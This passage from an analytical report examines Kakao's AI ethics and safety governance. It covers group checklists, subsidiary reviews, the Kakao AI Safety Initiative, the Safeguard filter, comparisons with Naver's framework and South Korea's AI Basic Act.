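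Kakao names at least four systems that group companies reviewed using these checks, and gives the month of each review but not the findings. Kakao Enterprise reviewed a test version of its AI Search in October 2024 and CenterFlow, an AI system for call centres, in November. Kakao Pay introduced its own checklist in February 2024 and reviewed a chatbot about shares that month, then an AI service that assesses users' insurance in October.

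### Stricter checks in some subsidiaries

Some subsidiaries went further than the group required. KakaoBank first grades each AI model as high, medium or low risk. The bank's checklist is optional for low-risk models and compulsory for the others. A separate governance team reviews the answers and can ask for corrections, and high-risk models also need approval from the bank's chief AI governance officer. Kakao describes no reviewer with similar authority in its account of the group procedure. KakaoBank also obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An outside assessor grants this certification for the bank's management system, not for individual models.

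Kakao Pay monitors 12 services that compare or recommend loans, savings, insurance and cards, a check relevant to the old accusation of secret manipulation. When someone changes a file containing one of the algorithms, the system sends an alert, and both the team responsible and the team doing the checks review the reason. This should catch an employee who quietly moves a favoured lender up the list, but it would not help much if management had approved the favouritism.

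The group's principles leave out conflicts between a company's income and its users' interests. Kakao Games comes closest to naming this problem. Its list of risks includes, under bias, giving some payment methods a better position because of their fees.

Kakao Healthcare asks doctors at partner hospitals and members of patients' associations to check the answers of its chatbot for PASTA, a blood sugar app. It also signs copyright contracts for the textbooks and reference works it uses as training data. Doctors and diabetics can spot mistakes that a chief technology officer would miss, so their checks may do more for the chatbot's safety than another form would. But these checks are the subsidiary's own practice, and Kakao does not present them as a rule for the group.

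### The tenth principle

In late 2024 Kakao added a principle on user autonomy. Under it, the company tries to prevent people from depending on AI so much that they lose some of their autonomy or endanger their physical, mental or social safety. Kakao says it added the principle because faults in the technology and over-reliance by users had together threatened human life in some cases, which it does not name.

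Kakao's 2024 report gives conflicting dates for the principle's creation, October on one page and November in the timeline. Kakao (2024) announced it on 26 November at a United Nations forum in Geneva. The most likely explanation is that Kakao settled the text in October and published it the next month. The report also names two different academic societies as advisers, one for AI ethics and one for AI law. The press release supports the first and quotes Byeon Sun-yong, a professor of ethics education at Seoul National University who helped with the text. Byeon called the principle a crucial response to over-dependence on AI services and obsession with them.

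Under the first nine principles, Kakao would mainly check whether the homework chatbot was accurate, fair and secure. The tenth adds a concern about dependence, because a chatbot that met those standards could still leave a pupil unable to write a paragraph alone, or become the only one she confides in. The principle is also commercially awkward for Kakao, because a company usually wants people to use its service more. Kakao says only that it will "endeavor" to prevent harmful dependence, and sets no limit on use.

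It is also uncertain how the principle reached developers. The subcommittee had agreed on the core checklist in June and took the checklist's questions from a tool that covered nine principles. Kakao's report does not mention a new question about dependence.

In the same revision, Kakao arranged the principles in three tiers. Social ethics is the universal principle, inclusiveness and human rights form the upper tier, and the remaining seven form the middle tier. Kakao says this clarifies the role of each principle. It does not say whether a higher principle prevails in a conflict, for example when a human rights concern calls for an explanation that would reveal a trade secret. Without such a rule, the tiers make little practical difference.

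### What the yearly reports count

Kakao published its first technology ethics report on 28 December 2023 and its second on 24 December 2024. According to Asia Economy, Kakao counted 11 committee meetings for 2023 and seven articles in its magazine *Tech Ethics*, written by six of the group's companies. For 2024 it counted nine more issues of the magazine and 40 activities across the group. Asia Economy's *Kakao Publishes '2024 Group Technology Ethics Report'... Enhancing Safety and Transparency* (2024) repeats the figure of 40 without examining it.

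The 40 activities vary widely. The Kakao ASI counts as one, and so does Kakao Enterprise's translation of its cloud documentation into English. Five consist of obtaining or keeping certificates, mostly for information security. The list also includes conference talks and a scheme for calling taxis from convenience stores. All three of Kakao Games' entries for 2024 were already on its list for 2023. Kakao also sorts the activities into four categories, whose totals come to 64 because many activities appear in more than one. Kakao Style belongs to the subcommittee but did not take part in the report.

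Counts like these can show that a company is paying attention to a subject and which parts of the group are busiest, but not whether a service became fairer or safer. To show that, Kakao would have to publish results, such as how many problems the companies found with the checklist and how many they fixed before release.

The 2024 report does contain one figure of this more useful kind, for Safebot, the program that hides abusive comments under news articles. It is an index of the monthly number of comments deleted after users reported them, set at 100 for the second half of 2020, when Kakao introduced Safebot. The index fell to 8.2 in 2022 and 5.3 in 2023. Kakao also replaced the comment section on Daum's news pages with a new format called TimeTalk in 2023, which could have lowered that year's number by itself, but most of the fall came earlier. Safebot probably caused some of it, though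 it is hard to say how much without the total number of comments in each year.

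## What the AI Safety Initiative took from the earlier commitments

Kakao announced the Kakao AI Safety Initiative (Kakao ASI) on 23 October 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification* (2024) describes it as a set of guidelines for reducing risk throughout the life of an AI system, from design to later updates. It consists of ethics principles, a risk management cycle and a decision-making structure.

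In each cycle, Kakao identifies a risk, assesses it and responds to it, and it repeats the cycle as a system develops. In its English account of the framework, Kakao calls a risk technical if the AI causes it and ethical if a human does. A chatbot that invents a court ruling would presumably be a technical risk, and a user who asks it to write a blackmail letter would be an ethical one. A model that marks down women's CVs is harder to classify, because it learned to do so from data that people chose. Kakao says the division helps it set priorities and plan responses, but does not explain how it handles a risk that has both causes.

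The human category is wide enough to include negligence and mistakes. It could also include managers deciding to favour their own business, as Kakao Mobility was accused of doing. But Kakao ASI covers only Kakao's own models and services, not those of its subsidiaries, and management makes the final decisions.

Decisions pass through three levels. The AI Safety team carries out the cycle, shares the results and keeps the framework up to date. Kakao's company-wide risk committee, the ERM Committee, reviews the results and identifies the questions management must decide. Management then gives final approval to release a model once its risk assessment is complete.

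### The parts Kakao already had

In its 2024 technology ethics report, Kakao states that it uses the Guidelines for Responsible AI, adopted in March 2023, as the ethics principles of Kakao ASI. Kakao did not write new principles for the framework, so it has the same gaps as the guidelines, such as the lack of a principle on training data.

The charter's role is less clear. Kakao (2025) describes the guidelines as a revision of the 2018 charter, which would make the charter an indirect source of Kakao ASI. The guidelines' first principle repeats the charter's first clause almost word for word. But Kakao Mobility and DK Techin adopted both documents in 2024, which would make little sense if the guidelines had replaced the charter. "Revision" is probably a loose description of two texts that share some wording and are both still in use.

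Kakao says the AI Guardians task force, part of the AI Safety team, took over the role of the AI Policy Support Task Force of April 2023. When a product team asks for a review, the task force gives the team its opinion and the results of a safety evaluation. The team makes improvements and then receives a final opinion. Staff responsible for law, privacy, security, external relations and publicity also take part. The safety evaluation may be the main addition, since Kakao mentions reviews and checklists in describing the earlier task force, but no such tests.

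The risk committee originated outside the ethics work. Kakao set it up in December 2022 to catch problems of every kind across the company. It meets on the last Thursday of each month, and risk officers report what they have gathered from their departments. Kakao ASI added AI to this process, which gave AI issues a defined route to management. Kakao's descriptions of the old Technology Ethics Committee do not mention such a route.

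The link between the cycle and Kakao's earlier work is only an inference. In December 2023 Ha Jin-hwa, a manager in Kakao's Human Rights and Technology Ethics Team, said that the company handled AI ethics by identifying risks, ranking the tasks and fixing the problems, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Shares AI Ethics Policy at International Event*. This is very close to the cycle that Kakao announced ten months later, especially as Kakao uses its risk assessments to set priorities. There was also some continuity of staff, as Ha was a senior manager for AI Safety by November 2025, according to Kakao. But Ha linked her steps to Kakao's human rights management, and most schemes for managing risk have similar steps, so both versions may just follow common practice.

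The 2023 self-assessment tool arranged its questions by stage of an AI system's life, and Kakao ASI also covers the stages from design to operation, but Kakao does not say that it took this arrangement from the tool. The core checklist treats data collection as a separate stage, while Kakao ASI names testing and updating but not data collection.

### What was new in 2024

Kakao created the AI Safety team in April 2024, the same month the Group Technology Ethics Subcommittee replaced the Technology Ethics Committee. Led by Kim Kyung-hoon, the team examines the technical, institutional and social risks of Kakao's AI and deals with ministries, journalists and civic groups. Kakao also lists improving the public image of its AI among the team's tasks, which could conflict with reporting bad results.

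The team belongs to Kanana X, the AI services unit that the subcommittee's chair also came from. Both bodies Kakao created that April were therefore close to the people who release its products. One advantage is that developers may consult a colleague earlier than they would a distant ethics office, but this closeness leaves the risk committee as the more independent check.

Kakao ASI also introduced a requirement that management approve models after two other reviews, though the chief executive's signature on the core checklist was a recent precedent. If such a rule had applied to Kakao Brain in 2021, a senior manager would have had to approve KoGPT knowing that its training data contained unfiltered abuse. Kakao does not say what result would lead management to refuse a model, or whether it has ever refused one.

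The most concrete addition was a filter, Safeguard by Kanana, which Kakao introduced in October 2024 alongside the framework. A second task force in the AI Safety team develops the filter and adapts it to each new service. It screens both what users type and what the AI answers, and unlike a list of banned words, it takes context into account. With Safeguard, Kakao took on the screening for its own services, whereas Kakao Brain had left it to users to install a checker for Karlo's images.

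In May 2025 Kakao published three versions of the filter for anyone to use, including commercially. The first detects hate speech, harassment and sexual material, according to Kakao (2025). The second, Siren, detects requests that could cause legal trouble over personal data or intellectual property. The third, Prompt, detects attempts to trick an AI system into misbehaving. Kakao reports that Safeguard did better in Korean than leading global models on the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the filter catches. Kakao ran this comparison itself and gave no scores in the announcement. In September 2025 Kakao was still extending the filter to AI-generated images and video, the kind of output for which Karlo had needed a filter.

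### The core checklist and Kakao ASI side by side

Kakao did not merge the new framework with the group's core checklist. The two differ mainly in who does the checking.

| | Core checklist | Kakao ASI |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Ten group companies, including Kakao | Kakao |
| Who assesses the risks | The technology or AI lead of the company releasing the service | The AI Safety team |
| Who reviews the result | The company's lawyers | The company-wide risk committee |
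| Who approves | The company's chief executive | Kakao's management |
| Role of the group's subcommittee | Receives and stores the list | None described |

Kakao's own services fall under both the checklist and the framework. Kakao describes the two in sequence but does not explain whether checklist answers are used in the risk assessment or whether teams have to answer similar questions twice.

The framework applies only to Kakao itself. This matters less than it would have a year earlier, because Kakao took over Kakao Brain's language and image models in June 2024. But the framework does not cover the AI that Kakao Mobility uses to assign taxis, for which the group requires only the checklist. Kakao could later extend the framework to the rest of the group. Kakao had a policy on its employees' use of generative AI from June 2023, and the group adopted its own in September 2024.

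### Outside influences

In May 2024, Kakao and 13 other companies, including Naver, Google and OpenAI, announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge at a side event of the AI Seoul Summit. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the pledge was voluntary. According to "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), the companies promised internal policies for identifying and evaluating risks, using the results of their evaluations throughout a model's life, and monitoring and responding to safety incidents. Kakao ASI, announced five months later, closely matches these promises. Kakao mentions the pledge in its 2024 report but does not present the framework as a way of keeping it. Still, the pledge probably influenced the framework's design, or at least its timing.

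The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from the same summit, are more demanding. Their signatories agreed to publish a framework for severe risks, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to release a model at all. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Naver and Samsung Electronics among the 16 original signatories, but not Kakao. The UK government (2024) first added names to the list in February 2025, after Kakao had announced its framework, so the commitments did not bind Kakao when it wrote Kakao ASI.

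This probably explains much of the difference between Kakao's framework and Naver's. NAVER (2024) first published its AI Safety Framework on 17 June, four months before Kakao ASI. It covers two dangers: loss of control, in which AI severely disempowers humanity, and misuse, such as developing biochemical weapons. Naver aims to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. If a general-purpose system needs more safeguards, Naver delays its release until they are in place. Kakao's 2024 report contains no such schedule or threshold. However, Kakao's framework covers ordinary mistakes and negligence, which are much more likely than biochemical weapons to affect KakaoTalk users.

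Kakao's and Naver's frameworks are more alike in structure than in content. Both distinguish dangers that come from the AI itself from those that come from people. Both send decisions from specialists to a company-wide risk group and then to a top body, which at Naver is the board or its risk management committee and at Kakao is the management that also runs the business. Kakao may well have borrowed from its rival, though it does not mention doing so. It already had its own risk committee, and both companies had signed the same pledge, so it could have arrived at a similar structure independently.

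The AI Alliance seems to have had less effect. In April 2024, Kakao became the first Korean member of this network of companies and research institutions, which IBM and Meta lead (Jo, 2024, *Kakao joins AI Alliance, promotes safe, responsible AI*). Kakao joined the working group on trust and safety. The Alliance promotes open-source AI, which may have encouraged Kakao to publish the Safeguard models, but Kakao does not trace any part of Kakao ASI to the Alliance.

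### Use in 2025 and 2026

According to Kakao, it applied the framework to its language model Kanana-1.5 in July 2025 and posted the safety results on its website. That December the Ministry of Science and ICT published the government's first safety evaluation of an AI model. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reported that the ministry had tested Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5, which scored higher on various benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral's 0.3. Both rival models were more than a year old by then, but Kakao had not carried out this evaluation itself.

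Kakao published another set of safety results on 18 August 2026, for two small Kanana-2 models. The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation* reports that the test had 9,560 items in 35 risk categories and that AI models graded the answers. Both Kanana models scored 0.70. Google's Gemma models of similar size scored 0.68 and 0.66, and Alibaba's Qwen models 0.58 and 0.62. Kakao had helped develop the test and announced the results three weeks after releasing the models. Even so, this is a clear advance on KoGPT and Karlo, for which Kakao Brain published no measure of bias. Kakao now plans to assess every in-house model before release, which suggests that it had not always done so.

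The older commitments also remained in use. At a UN forum in November 2025, Kakao presented the guidelines and the core checklist as current policy and said that Safeguard was running in its major AI services. The group's 2025 technology ethics report, published on 31 December, covers a new training video for employees, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Publishes '2025 Technology Ethics Report'... Develops Youth Protection Checklist* (2025). One of its themes is teaching users to keep control of their own use of technology, which fits the tenth principle, on user autonomy.

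South Korea's AI Basic Act turned some of these voluntary promises into legal duties on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users in advance when a product uses generative AI and must label what it produces, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Failing to give notice can bring a fine of up to 30 million won. For especially powerful models, the act also requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, which is almost the same as Kakao's cycle. Kakao announced its framework two months before the National Assembly passed the act, but it had taken part in several government advisory groups on AI in 2024 and may have anticipated the requirement.

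Kakao first adjusted to the act in December 2025, when it revised its terms of service to promise notice of AI-generated results from 4 February 2026. The same revision allowed it to analyse users' records and patterns of use, and treated seven days of silence as consent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Revises Terms Ahead of AI Service Launch* (2025). Users objected that Kakao was trying to collect too much data. Kakao replied that any additional collection of personal data would need separate consent, but in February it decided to delete the clause on patterns of use, as Financial News' *If I didn't turn this 'thing' off, will all my personal data* (2026) reported. Kakao kept the promise to give notice of AI-generated results.

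The act also gives people affected by AI a right to a clear explanation, as far as this is technically and reasonably feasible. In late 2025, Kakao's transparency principle still had its exception for competitiveness. The law may now require Kakao to give users explanations that the principle would let it withhold to stay competitive.

Kakao cited the act again in July 2026, when it announced a panel of seven outside experts to advise the group's subcommittee, by then called the AI & Technology Ethics Subcommittee. The members include Byeon Sun-yong, who had helped with the tenth principle, and Kim Myung-ju, the director of South Korea's AI Safety Research Institute, according to *Kakao Launches External Advisory Panel on AI Ethics* (Lee, 2026). Kakao also conducts joint research with Kim's institute, so Kim is not a complete outsider. The panel can only advise, but Kakao has promised to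 reflect its recommendations in company policy and to make its activities public.
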